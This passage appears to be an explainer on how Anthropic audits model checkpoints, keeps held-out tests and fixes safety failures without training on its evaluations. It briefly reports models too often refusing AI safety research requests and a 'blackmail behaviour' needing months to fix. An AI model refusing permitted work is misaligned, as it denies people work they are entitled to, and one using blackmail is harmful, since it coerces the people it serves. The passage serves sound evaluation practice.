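Anthropic describes a compromise with three layers. The outer layer is its audits and its monitoring of training and real use, which it doesn't train on or use to refine a fix. When these reveal a problem, the team builds a small, separate test that reproduces it and tries fixes on that test. The data for the fix come from a third source.

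This is much better than training on the audit, but the outer layer still influences development by determining which problems the team tries to fix. After many rounds, the remaining problems will increasingly be ones that the outer layer can't detect. The developer should therefore leave at least one test unused until they believe the work is finished. If the candidate fails and training continues, the next final check needs a new test.

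The developer should also record how many candidates it tested, which tests each one failed and what it changed afterwards. A pass on the first attempt and a pass after nine failures can look the same in a table of final results, although they may justify very different levels of confidence. For outside tests, the record should identify the version tested.

When a checkpoint fails a safety test, finding the cause is the best way to avoid hiding the problem. Anthropic noticed that its models too often refused to help with AI safety research. It traced this to an imbalance between sets of training data, which had taught the models to refuse requests with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so a lower refusal rate on those requests is good evidence that the fix worked.

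Anthropic needed several months to develop a fix for the blackmail behaviour, and it used training data very different from the test. It has deliberately left some other problems unfixed because it has not studied their causes closely enough. If the cause of a serious failure is still unknown, a later checkpoint that passes the same test should not count as fixed. The developer can test that checkpoint in new situations where the same failure would be likely, limit what the model may do, or go back to a checkpoint from before the problem appeared.
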